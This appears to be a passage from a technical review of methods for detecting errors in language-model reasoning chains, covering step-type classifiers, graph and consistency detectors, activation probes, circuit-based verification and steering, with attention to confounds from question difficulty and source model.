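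Every qualifying opening starts a new step, which lasts until the next qualifying opening. Three language models were given descriptions of the seven categories and sorted 350 sample steps into them. Their choices matched the clustering in 70–76% of cases, compared with 14% expected by chance.

Backtracking rarely changes the overall approach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 1,294 examples of backtracking on graduate-level science questions, labeling 85.4% as rechecking a single calculation or fact and 1.6% as abandoning the overall approach.

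One published example shows two weaknesses of the data. A model looks for the integer roots of x⁴ + 5x³ + 9x² − x − 14 = 0 and concludes, "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2." ReasonOps classes this sentence as qualifying, although it states a conclusion. It also marks the chain as incorrect, even though 1 and −2 are the right roots. The automatic grader may have rejected the format of the answer, or the model may have written something different after its reasoning.

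Grading errors matter most where wrong answers are rare. On MATH-500, only about 310 of the 5,794 chains count as wrong. If the grader had rejected 2% of the correct chains, those chains would make up more than a third of the "wrong" class.

### Summary features against a sequence model

Lee and colleagues trained two detectors on these moves. *Op-XGB* uses boosted trees on 117 summary features, which include each move's share of the whole chain and of each quarter, how often one move follows another, and how long runs of the same move last. It also receives weighted counts of up to 8,000 words from the sentence openings. The *Operator Sequence Transformer* (OST) has about 800,000 weights and reads the moves in order, without any words.

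The OST learns from pairs of chains for the same problem, one right and one wrong. A *contrastive loss* penalises it unless the right chain gets the higher score. Lee and colleagues don't give a formula, but a common version is:

L = −ln σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the right and wrong chains, and σ is the logistic function. If the right chain scores 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4, the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, it is 1.17. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so detecting that a problem is hard doesn't reduce the OST's training loss. It does reduce Op-XGB's, because Op-XGB learns from individual chains.

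The main test used 33,209 chains for 586 problems from six of the benchmarks. It used five-fold cross-validation, with all chains for a problem kept in the same fold. The table gives the within-problem AUC, which compares only attempts at the same problem.

| Method | Trained on all six benchmarks together | Trained on each benchmark separately |
|---|---|---|
| Op-XGB | 0.701 | 0.723 |
| OST | 0.701 | 0.703 |
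| Number of steps opening with "wait" | 0.600 | 0.603 |
| Share of backtracking steps | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| The model judging its own chain | 0.512 | 0.512 |

This is the cleanest comparison so far between summary features and a sequence model, because both detectors were tested on the same chains and splits with the same measure. With joint training, they tied. Op-XGB's features already record which quarter of the chain a move occurs in and which move comes next, so the tie suggests that the exact sequence adds little beyond that.

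The comparison between Op-XGB and the OST isn't perfectly controlled. Op-XGB also reads words, and the OST is trained to make the same comparison that the test measures. The OST's training also stopped based on its within-problem AUC on a validation fold, so its final score is slightly too high if it was computed on that same fold. Training Op-XGB on the 117 features alone and the OST on shuffled moves would isolate the value of order.

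The trained detectors' advantage over simple word counting varies by benchmark. On AIME, the OST scored 0.801 with joint training, against 0.679 for counting "wait". On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, both trained detectors scored 0.635 and counting "wait" scored 0.633.

The models judged their own work poorly, with an AUC of 0.512. If the verdicts were a plain yes or no, that AUC means the models rejected wrong chains only about 2.4 percentage points more often than right ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor performance to overconfidence, since the models approved right and wrong chains at similar rates.

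Lee and colleagues also tested both detectors on the first part of each chain. They retrained Op-XGB for every length but trained the OST only once, on full chains.

| Share of the chain | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op-XGB, retrained | 0.620 | 0.647 | 0.661 | 0.682 | 0.699 |
| OST, trained once | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.688 | 0.701 |

The first tenth of the chain gives the OST about half of its final advantage over chance.

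### Recognising the model instead of the error

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but in this study the attempts come from 12 models, each contributing up to five chains per problem. With five from each, at most about one in twelve pairs of a right and a wrong chain can come from the same model. In the other pairs, a detector can improve its score by recognising the stronger model, even if it can't detect any errors. The contrastive loss also rewards this if its training pairs mix models in the same way.

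Suppose six models solve each problem in 90% of their attempts and the other six in 60%. The stronger group then produces 60% of the correct chains but only 20% of the wrong ones. A detector that only recognises which group a chain came from would have a within-problem AUC of 0.70, almost exactly the score of Op-XGB and the OST.

Op-XGB's features are well suited to identifying which model wrote the reasoning. When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the same features for this task, it reached an average AUC of 0.987 and identified the correct model out of 12 in 79.9% of cases. The OST isn't given the words, so it may identify models less well. But the moves also differ between models: Kimi models use more constraining, and Claude models use more grounding.

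Lee and colleagues report no control for the source model, so the size of this effect is unknown. They acknowledge that move frequencies partly capture habits of particular models and don't fully generalise to others.

Two of their findings would fit this explanation. The first is the early signal, since a model's style is visible before it has done much reasoning. The second is from easy problems, which more than two thirds of the models solve. On these, the combined share of the first four moves in the table exceeded that of the other three by 44.2 percentage points in right chains and by 7.5 in wrong ones. This gap alone predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.76 on easy problems, but did no better than chance on hard ones (0.48). Wrong chains on easy problems come disproportionately from the few models that fail them, so those models' habits could explain the difference between right and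 wrong chains. Alternatively, reflection may accompany mistakes on easy problems.

Researchers could settle the question with existing data by comparing only attempts by the same model at the same problem, or by checking how well the model's name alone predicts success. The same concern applies to *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), which fits one logistic regression to the kinds of reasoning in 500 chains from five models.

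### Detectors trained on one model at a time

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, trained a separate detector for each source model, which avoids this problem. They built a graph of each chain by using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify whether the later step in a pair followed from the earlier one, repeated it, commented on it or was unrelated to it. A graph neural network, which updates each step's vector using the steps linked to it, then predicted whether the answer was right. The network received the steps' positions and links but none of their text.

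The table shows accuracy on 545 chains that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tree-based method comes from *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025).

| Detector and input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on length | 65.9% |
| Sequence model on the steps' features in order | 66.1% |
| Tree of the reasoning | 68.2% |
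| Feed-forward network on pooled step and link features | 68.4% |
| Graph neural network on the full graph | 70.5% |

Here too, a sequence model has no advantage over a summary, although the summary also includes information about the links. Each test used 100 chains, and the scores had standard deviations of 2.3 to 4.1 points across 11 splits, so the ranking of the detectors is uncertain.

This experiment compares different questions, so differences in difficulty can help the detector. Banfi and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test, in which the graph detector chose among five chains that the same DeepSeek model had written for the same MMLU-Pro question. Its choices were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for an average chain and 68.3% for a perfect selector.

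Neither difficulty nor the source model can explain that gain, so it is stronger evidence than ReasonOps provides that the structure of a chain distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. Length may still contribute, because the detector's rankings correlated with rankings by length at above 0.4. The comparison also leaves out majority voting, which needs no detector.

### Contradictions between chains

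Several reasoning chains for the same question may agree on the answer but contradict one another in their steps. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) presents R2PE, a benchmark that tests whether such contradictions reveal wrong answers. It combines eight data sets and six main language models into 45 subsets, with about 38,300 questions and five chains per question. Each question's label shows whether the most common answer among its chains is correct.

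Xu and colleagues did not train a classifier on this data. They used an existing model that estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. For chains A and B, with sentences a_i and b_j, their score is:

score(A, B) = min_j max_i [support(a_i, b_j) − contradiction(a_i, b_j)]

The method finds the best support in chain A for each sentence of chain B and keeps the score of the least-supported sentence. Consistency is the average of these scores over all ordered pairs of chains and ranges from −1 to 1. If N of the five chains agree on the answer, the agreement score is 2(N − 2.5)/5. The *process discernibility score* (PDS) is the mean of consistency and agreement. The method flags an answer when its PDS falls below a fixed threshold.

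One example question is about the nationality of an actor in a film. Four chains answer "American" and one gives the correct answer, "Canadian". The agreement score is 0.6, so a method that only counted answers would accept "American". But the chains disagree about who the actor is, which lowers the PDS below its threshold of zero and correctly triggers a warning.

Xu and colleagues report that PDS raises F1, with "wrong" as the target class, by an average of 5.1 points over counting answers, but the average gain in their published scores for the 45 subsets is 4.9 points. Gains by data set range from 2.3 points on a task about dialogue in plays to 8.2 on 2WikiMultihop, where questions require combining facts from several documents. The gain is 4.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH.

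Some of this improvement comes from where the thresholds fall. On physics questions answered by Gemini Pro, F1 rose from 65.9 to 88.4, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 79.1 to 78.5. Across all subsets, that area rose by about three points. The average F1 of 66 for PDS is also only slightly above the 64 you would get by flagging every question in the combined data. This comparison is rough, because flagging every question gives a much lower F1 on subsets with fewer wrong answers.

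Part of the remaining gain comes from the final answers. When Xu and colleagues removed the final answers from the chains before checking for contradictions, the average improvement fell from 7.0 to 3.1 points on HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine several facts, and from 8.2 to 4.8 points on 2WikiMultihop. Exact matching can treat "American" and "from the United States" as different answers, while a model that compares meaning may not.

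False alarms offset many of the errors that PDS catches. On HotpotQA with GPT-4, PDS flagged 68 wrong answers on which the chains agreed, but also 53 right ones. Errors by the sentence-comparison model caused 18 of the 53 false alarms. In another 14, the chains did contradict each other but still reached the right answer. Those 14 count as false alarms because the labels reflect only the final answer, although at least one chain in each case probably contained a false statement.

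In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether detectors depend on the final answer. In one version of each chain they replaced the answer with the correct one, and in another they deleted the steps that state it. On a subset of GPQA with Gemma-3-27B, the existing detector RACE had a ROC-AUC of 0.24 on the first version and 0.59 on the second, although the rest of the reasoning was the same.

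The paper's own method, TRACT, uses signs such as increasing hedging, irregular step lengths and differences in vocabulary between ten chains for the same question. It scored 0.74 both with and without the answer steps in the input, because it removes those steps before measuring anything. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark with the answer steps deleted, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. TRACT and PDS score a question's whole set of chains, so they can't identify which chain is wrong, and hard questions may raise their scores.

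### Errors that the wording doesn't reveal

Text-based detectors can work with closed models, although a service that shows only a summary of the reasoning may omit the original sentence openings. Running times vary widely. ReasonOps classifies the moves in a chain in less than a millisecond, while building one of Banfi and colleagues' graphs took 2.28 minutes on average on a consumer graphics card. Text classifiers can also label steps while a model is still writing. In *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) trained small ones to do this, though they used the labels to shorten reasoning rather than to find errors.

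Detectors based on word counts and moves miss errors that don't change the form of a step. "So we have 12 + 5 = 18" has the same opening, length and role as "So we have 12 + 5 = 17". The graphs of Banfi and colleagues have a similar limitation. The team used labels from GPT-5 Mini to train a network to find steps with internal errors, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. It identified only 7.9% of the clearly wrong steps and 7.0% of the partly wrong ones.

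Adding a calculator would catch the arithmetic slip but not every error. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined solutions to grade-school math problems written by models trained only on valid reasoning. On problems that required deeper reasoning than those in training, more than half of the invalid chains of reasoning passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. Their errors were found only when the chains were compared with how the quantities in the problem depend on one another.

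## Detectors that read internal activations

A probe is a detector trained on a model's hidden states. These states hold far more information than the model needs to choose the next word, so they may differ between a correct step and a confident slip such as "12 + 5 = 18", even when the wording and token probabilities look normal. A probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the hidden states.

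### How to train a probe

Researchers run each reasoning chain through the model that wrote it and save the hidden states. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a 1,000-token chain produces about 131 million numbers (32 layers × 1,000 tokens × 4,096 numbers per vector), so they have to pick a layer and reduce each step to a single vector, h. A linear probe is logistic regression on that vector. Its weights define a direction in hidden-state space, and the score depends only on how far h lies along that direction. A nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer of, for example, 16 units. Even the linear probe has 4,097 parameters, so it can easily overfit.

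The best layer to probe varies. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, got their best results from middle layers, though other layers did nearly as well. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions and found that one type of failure was easiest to detect at layer 17 of 32 in a Llama model but at layer 5 of 28 in a Qwen model. Researchers usually train a probe on every layer and keep the one that does best on validation data.

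The simplest vector for a step is the hidden state at its last token, which can contain information from all earlier tokens. *Pooling* combines the hidden states of all the step's tokens, by averaging them or by taking the largest value of each entry. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on a different task, predicting whether a model would give a harmful response. Last-token probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.72, against 0.91 for average pooling and 0.93 for maximum pooling. Part of the gap came from the training data, as last-token probes averaged about 0.86 when trained on the models' own chains but only 0.53 when trained on responses inserted into a template.

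Averaging activations over the whole chain so far gives a new step little influence. After 1,000 tokens, a new step of 20 tokens contributes only 2% of the average. Lu and colleagues therefore pool only within the current step and give later tokens more weight. In a step of five tokens, the weights are 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.31. For a Llama model, this pooling method raised the ROC-AUC for detecting wrong steps from 0.82 to 0.88.

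### Probes at intermediate answers

In a long chain of reasoning, a model often proposes an answer, checks it and then proposes another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge whether each of these intermediate answers was correct. They started a new chunk at paragraphs containing words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and merged chunks until each one held an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash then labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, but nobody checked the reasoning. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token.

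The study covered six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, three mathematics datasets and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The selected probe was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, although the selection rule favoured linear probes because it took the smallest of the ten most accurate. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama.

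| Data | Test questions (answers) | ROC-AUC | Calibration error | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,317 (11,228) | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| MATH | 491 (3,380) | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AIME | 30 (323) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| KnowLogic | 320 (2,596) | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The highest accuracy in the table, on AIME, is the least impressive because the published precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the answers were right. Rejecting every answer would have given an accuracy of 0.88. The ROC-AUC is better evidence that the detector can tell right answers from wrong ones, though on AIME it is based on only 30 questions. Calibration was good on most data sets, with errors between 0.01 and 0.14 across the six models.

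For the Llama-based model, probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 in one direction and 0.83 in the other, but the same probes scored only 0.56 and 0.63 on KnowLogic. A probe trained on KnowLogic still ranked mathematics answers fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.74 to 0.81, but its calibration error rose to between 0.17 and 0.31. The transfer tables for the other five models appear to repeat the Llama-based model's scores as their reference values, so the gains and losses they list aren't reliable.

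The probe could also predict an answer's correctness before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% at the end. However, about 77% of the training answers were right, so accepting every answer might be more accurate than using the early predictions. Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained in long reasoning, and suggest that such training strengthens the signal. But that model gives one answer per question, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model.

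In the practical test, the software ended a chain as soon as the probe's score for an answer passed a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 reduced token use by 24% and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full chains, a difference of about two questions. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19% and left accuracy unchanged. Stopping every chain after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token use.

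Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode correctness but fail to use it efficiently. The tokens saved by early stopping show that chains often continue after reaching a right answer, but not what the probe detects, because a probe that recognised easy questions would also stop those chains early. The experiment also didn't change any activations, so it can't establish whether the signal affects the answer. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) add in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* that MATH was public before these models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers. They also found that 56.7% of one model's AIME chains exceeded the 10,000-token limit of the early-stopping experiment.

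### How much a step changes between layers

Wei and colleagues don't use the hidden states as direct inputs. Their method, SARE (step-aware reasoning energy), measures how much the relations among a step's tokens change from one layer to the next. For each layer, they build a table G of the similarities between every pair of tokens in the step, adjusted so that its rows and columns average zero. They compare the tables of neighbouring layers with a measure called *centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

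CKA(G, G′) = tr(G G′) / (‖G‖ ‖G′‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the denominator removes the effect of overall size. The step's energy is the sum of 1 − CKA over all pairs of neighbouring layers, so it increases when a layer reorganises the hidden states but not when it scales them all equally. Suppose a step has three tokens, each with a single number as its hidden state: 1, 0 and −1. If the next layer doubles them to 2, 0 and −2, CKA is 1 and the energy doesn't increase. If they become 1, −1 and 0, CKA is 0.25 and the energy rises by 0.75.

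The data are chains from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each on six data sets, mostly 800 chains per model and data set, labeled by whether the final answer is correct. The main detector is a logistic regression on the 12 summary features and the chain's token count. Wei and colleagues also tested it without token count, which shows what energy contributes by itself. The table gives results for mathematics, with "wrong" as the target class. The scores for flagging every chain are calculated from the published shares of wrong answers.

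| Data and model | F1, flag every chain | F1, token count | F1, SARE without token count | Share of chains wrong | Precision-recall area, token count | Precision-recall area, full SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-3-4B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
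| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MATH, Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MATH, Phi-4-mini | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Across the 18 combinations of data and model, SARE's mean F1 is 0.679 both with and without token count, while token count alone gets 0.672. But flagging every chain does nearly as well. SARE without token count beats flagging every chain by more than 0.03 in only one combination, Gemma on MATH. Choosing the threshold to maximise F1 is probably part of the reason, because when scores separate the classes poorly, the best F1 often comes from flagging almost everything.

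The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, gives better evidence that energy carries information. The full detector beats token count in 14 of the 18 combinations, by 0.03 on average and by 0.25 for Phi-4-mini on GSM8K. Each test set has only about 160 chains, so the individual differences are uncertain.

The comparison with confidence scores is less reliable. On five data sets, all four confidence baselines for the Llama model have precision-recall areas below the share of wrong chains, which is worse than a random ranking. That would happen if the calculation treated high confidence as a sign of error. On StrategyQA, these baselines have an F1 of 0 and an area of exactly 0. An area of 0 is impossible when at least 30% of the chains are wrong, and a threshold chosen to maximize F1 could have flagged every chain and scored between 0.46 and 0.58. A mistake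 in the computation is a more likely explanation than the limitation of confidence scores on true-or-false questions that Wei and colleagues suggest.

Wrong chains tended to have lower energy in their final steps. Wei and colleagues describe this as a correlation and did not test whether raising a step's energy would prevent errors. Calling the measure "effort" is an interpretation. Energy ranged from about 2 to 7 in the Llama model and 10 to 27.5 in Gemma, so its values aren't comparable between models.

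### New errors and inherited errors

A step can be wrong in itself, or it can correctly build on an earlier error. Lu and colleagues trained one probe for each case, treating every sentence as a step and giving it two labels. The step label records whether the sentence introduces something incorrect or unsupported, and the prefix label records whether the reasoning so far has gone off track. In the chain 12, 18, 2 about Ana's change, the final subtraction introduces no new error, but the prefix is still off track. If the model corrects the 18 to 17, the prefix can be labeled on track again.

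Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels after being told whether the final answer was right. The last prefix's label had to match whether the answer was right, so it is in effect a final-answer label. When errors cancel, as in 12, 18, 3, this rule requires the last prefix to be labeled on track even though the last step is wrong. Lu and colleagues discarded chains in which such a recovery followed a long run of off-track steps, typically five or more, so their detectors had fewer examples of right answers with flawed reasoning to learn from.

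The data set has about 200,000 steps from three models, on questions that require combining facts or hard reasoning. Both probes use the weighted pooling described above. The prefix probe also receives the step probe's score and is penalized in training for keeping its own score low when the step probe's is high. The table gives ROC-AUC, and the figures in brackets are for an average over all tokens so far.

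| Model | Error in this step | Prefix off track, all steps | Prefix off track, last step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.878 (0.823) | 0.873 (0.867) | 0.727 (0.611) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.867 (0.810) | 0.880 (0.867) | 0.811 (0.787) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8B) | 0.933 (0.904) | 0.880 (0.873) | 0.922 (0.913) |

The drop at the last step for Llama probably occurs because late prefixes are off track more often than early ones. A probe tested on all steps benefits from distinguishing late steps from early ones, but this doesn't help when only last steps are compared. The probe's accuracy on last steps was 78%, while flagging every chain would give about 73%, judging by the share of wrong answers before filtering.

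Detecting new errors also became harder as chains grew. For Llama, the ROC-AUC of the step probe fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the chain to 0.82 in the last. In the published examples, the prefix score rose quickly after an error but took several correct steps to fall after a correction, so a system that used it would wrongly flag chains that had already recovered. Lu and colleagues studied detection but not intervention, so their results don't establish whether either signal causes errors.

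Chrabąszcz and colleagues also followed probe scores through a chain, but used them to predict the final answer. They trained probes on ProcessBench and tested them on chains from seven models on GSM8K and MATH. Using a single score per chain gave a ROC-AUC of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. They also computed the score at every token and summarised the series by its trend, volatility and other features. When they trained a classifier on these features for six MATH topics and tested it on the seventh, the ROC-AUC rose by 0.063 on average.

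The hand-made features beat a one-dimensional convolutional network that read the same series, which again favours summary features over a sequence model. Transfer between GSM8K and MATH was weaker. The features improved results for only two of the seven models, both Gemma models whose original probes did badly on GSM8K. Some of that improvement may be trivial, since reversing the scores of a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.31 gives one with 0.69. For mathematics, the first 5% of the chain gave nearly the best performance, so question difficulty may again explain much of the signal.

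### A graph of each step's computation

A probe can indicate that a step is probably wrong without revealing which part of the computation failed. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to get closer to the cause with a method called CRV (circuit-based reasoning verification). It has four stages:

1. In every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they replace the feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately, with a *transcoder*. This is a network trained to imitate the block using 131,072 features, of which only 128 can be active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as multiplication.
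2. At the last token of each step, they trace the influences on the model's output backwards. The result is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are input tokens, active features and possible outputs, and whose links show how strongly one affects another.
3. They keep the nodes and links with the most influence and measure the graph: the number of active features, how strong they are, which layers they belong to, how densely they connect, and how uncertain the output is.
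4. Boosted trees use these measurements to classify the step as correct or incorrect.

The data are Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps, and for the two artificial tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept only labels that a program confirmed. They removed everything after the first wrong step, so the detector never has to judge a step that builds on an earlier error. In a sample of about 700 steps from the artificial tasks, human labels matched the Llama model's in 84.1% of cases, and pairs of human annotators agreed in 87.3%.

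The table gives ROC-AUC for each task. The best untrained baseline is a fixed formula based on the model's output probabilities or scores, and the hidden-state probe is a logistic regression on the step's average hidden state.

| Test task (share of steps wrong) | Best untrained baseline | Hidden-state probe | CRV trained on Boolean | CRV trained on arithmetic | CRV trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
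| Boolean (0.2%) | 0.588 | 0.529 | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 |
| Arithmetic (1.2%) | 0.765 | 0.542 | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 |
| GSM8K (6.6%) | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 |

CRV beats every baseline when the training and test tasks match. The Boolean test set has only about 50 wrong steps, but Hanley and McNeil's formula still gives an AUROC range of about 0.68 to 0.84. The gain over the baselines is largest in arithmetic, though errors there are so rare that precision is still low. At a threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, CRV also flags 37% of correct ones, or about 32 false alarms for every error caught.

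The advantage over ordinary probes is probably smaller than it appears in the table. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, the layer selected for the hidden-state probe was layer 0, which contains the word vectors before the model has processed them. That baseline therefore used only an average of the step's word vectors. Lu and colleagues got 0.878 from a probe on the same Llama model, although their questions and labels were different.

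The structure of the graph also seems to matter less than the other measurements. On arithmetic, removing the features that describe how nodes connect lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the strength and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 0.883. Logistic regression performed about as well as the boosted trees overall, with slightly better results on Boolean expressions and GSM8K and slightly worse results on arithmetic.

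The detectors lost most of their gain when trained on one task and tested on another. Five of the six transfers in the table fall below the best untrained baseline, and two of the six are worse than chance. The only one above the baseline, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beats it slightly. Zhao and colleagues infer that different kinds of error leave different patterns, but the detectors may also have learned what difficult steps look like in each task. On GSM8K, a graph computed before the model wrote the step worked as well (0.703) as one computed afterwards (0.702), so the signal there may come from conditions that make an error likely rather than from the error itself. In arithmetic, the later graph did better, at 0.925 against 0.860.

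Zhao and colleagues then changed individual features to test whether they cause errors. In one chain, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding 5 + 9 = 14, it wrongly multiplied 14 by 7. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers found a strongly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and regenerated the step, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer, 147. In a second chain, the model calculated −1 − 41 instead of −1 × 41, and strengthening a multiplication feature corrected it.

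These interventions are direct evidence that the two features affected the model's choice of operation. They are much weaker evidence about the graph patterns that CRV uses. Zhao and colleagues report only two cases, give no count of failed attempts, and could see in both cases which operation was wrong. Suppressing multiplication would presumably cause an error in a step that needed it. CRV also requires far too much computation for routine checking, as they acknowledge, because it builds a graph for every step and needs a transcoder for every layer.

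### Steering along a correctness direction

*Steering* tests whether a signal affects behaviour by changing the hidden state while the model is writing:

h′ = h + βu

Here u is a direction, such as the weights of a linear probe, and β sets how far to move the activations along it. If the model's reasoning depends on where its activations lie along u, moving them towards "correct" should produce more right answers.

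Nwadike and colleagues tested this on a model with 3 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on number puzzles. For each state, they could calculate exactly whether the target was still reachable without backtracking. This label resembles a rollout label but doesn't depend on the model's ability. They also used final-answer labels. Mean-difference directions from the two kinds of label agreed best in the attention heads, but their cosine similarity there was only about 0.5. The direction for "this state can still lead to the target" is therefore different from the direction for "this chain will succeed".

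Probes predicted the final answer with a ROC-AUC of about 0.94 by the end of the chain, but steering the model along similar directions did not consistently improve its answers. The researchers tried steering with probe weights, the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect chains, and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. Among 256 test puzzles, the mean-difference direction corrected five answers and spoiled four, the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and probe weights applied to all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering at more points changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Tests of this size can rule out a large benefit but not a gain of one or two percentage points.

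Liu got a similar result with larger models and medical questions. Liu used a probe to pick out, from chains with wrong answers, those on questions that the model got right in at least 60% of its samples. The probe was 71.6% accurate, modestly above the 66.7% from always choosing the larger class. Liu then tried 29 steering settings on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,273 questions, and the model's accuracy barely changed. Nine settings on a Qwen model changed its accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

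However, removing the direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Pushing the hidden states along the component shared by all types of failure lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Liu concludes that the failure signal overlaps with information the model needs to answer questions. These drops in accuracy are evidence that the model uses those parts of its hidden states, but they don't show that the signal causes the original errors or that reversing it would fix them.

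These failures are compatible with CRV's two corrections, which targeted a particular operation at a particular step. A general push towards "correct" contains no information about whether to add or multiply. Nwadike and colleagues also cite studies that raised accuracy by steering specific behaviours, such as excessive reflection.

A probe can be useful as a warning even if it doesn't control the model. Liu used one to decide when the model should decline to answer. On new test questions, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.610, compared with at most 0.569 for five measures of uncertainty. On the original questions, agreement among ten sampled chains scored 0.804 and a probe scored 0.716, but the agreement method requires ten times as much generation.

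## Tests that control for question difficulty and length

Most of the detectors described so far ranked chains from many questions together, so they could do well by recognising hard questions instead of flawed reasoning. Several studies have tried to separate these two abilities.

### Two kinds of comparison in one score

ROC-AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and a wrong chain, that a detector ranks properly, with ties counting as half. The two chains in a pair answer either the same question or different questions. Let N_same and N_diff be the numbers of same-question and different-question pairs, and let A_within and A_between be the shares that the detector ranks properly. The detector then ranks N_same × A_within + N_diff × A_between pairs properly, and dividing by the total number of pairs gives:

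AUC_pooled = λ A_within + (1 − λ) A_between

Here λ = N_same / (N_same + N_diff), the share of pairs that come from the same question.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two questions. Nine attempts at question A are right, but only one at question B is. A detector gives every attempt at A a score of 1 and every attempt at B a score of 0, so its scores don't distinguish right attempts from wrong ones on the same question.

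| Correct chain from | Wrong chain from | Pairs | Ranked properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| B | B | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| A | B | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled ROC-AUC is 0.90, but the within-problem AUC is 9/18 = 0.5, no better than chance. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to argue for reporting the two AUCs separately.

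With more questions, the within-problem part has almost no effect on the pooled score. If there are 50 questions like A and 50 like B, λ falls from 0.18 to 0.0036. The same detector still scores 0.900, and ranking the attempts at each question perfectly would raise its score only to 0.902.

With one chain per question, as in EvalQReason and the uncertainty trace profiles, λ is zero, so a high score could come from a detector that finds errors or from one that only finds hard questions. The within-problem AUC distinguishes between the two. If researchers have only one chain per question, they can check whether the detector improves on a *question-only baseline*, a predictor that uses only information about the question.

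### A probe that worked after four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reported that a probe could predict the outcome of a reasoning chain almost as soon as the chain began. Qwen3-8B generated one chain for each of 1,500 MATH problems, half from levels 1 and 2, the easiest in the study, and half from levels 4 and 5. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states, pooled over the last four tokens before a cut. With the cut after the fourth token of reasoning, its ROC-AUC was 0.84 and its accuracy was 0.76. Entropy and length together reached at most 0.59 at eight tokens. David concluded that models assess their own chances of success within a few tokens.

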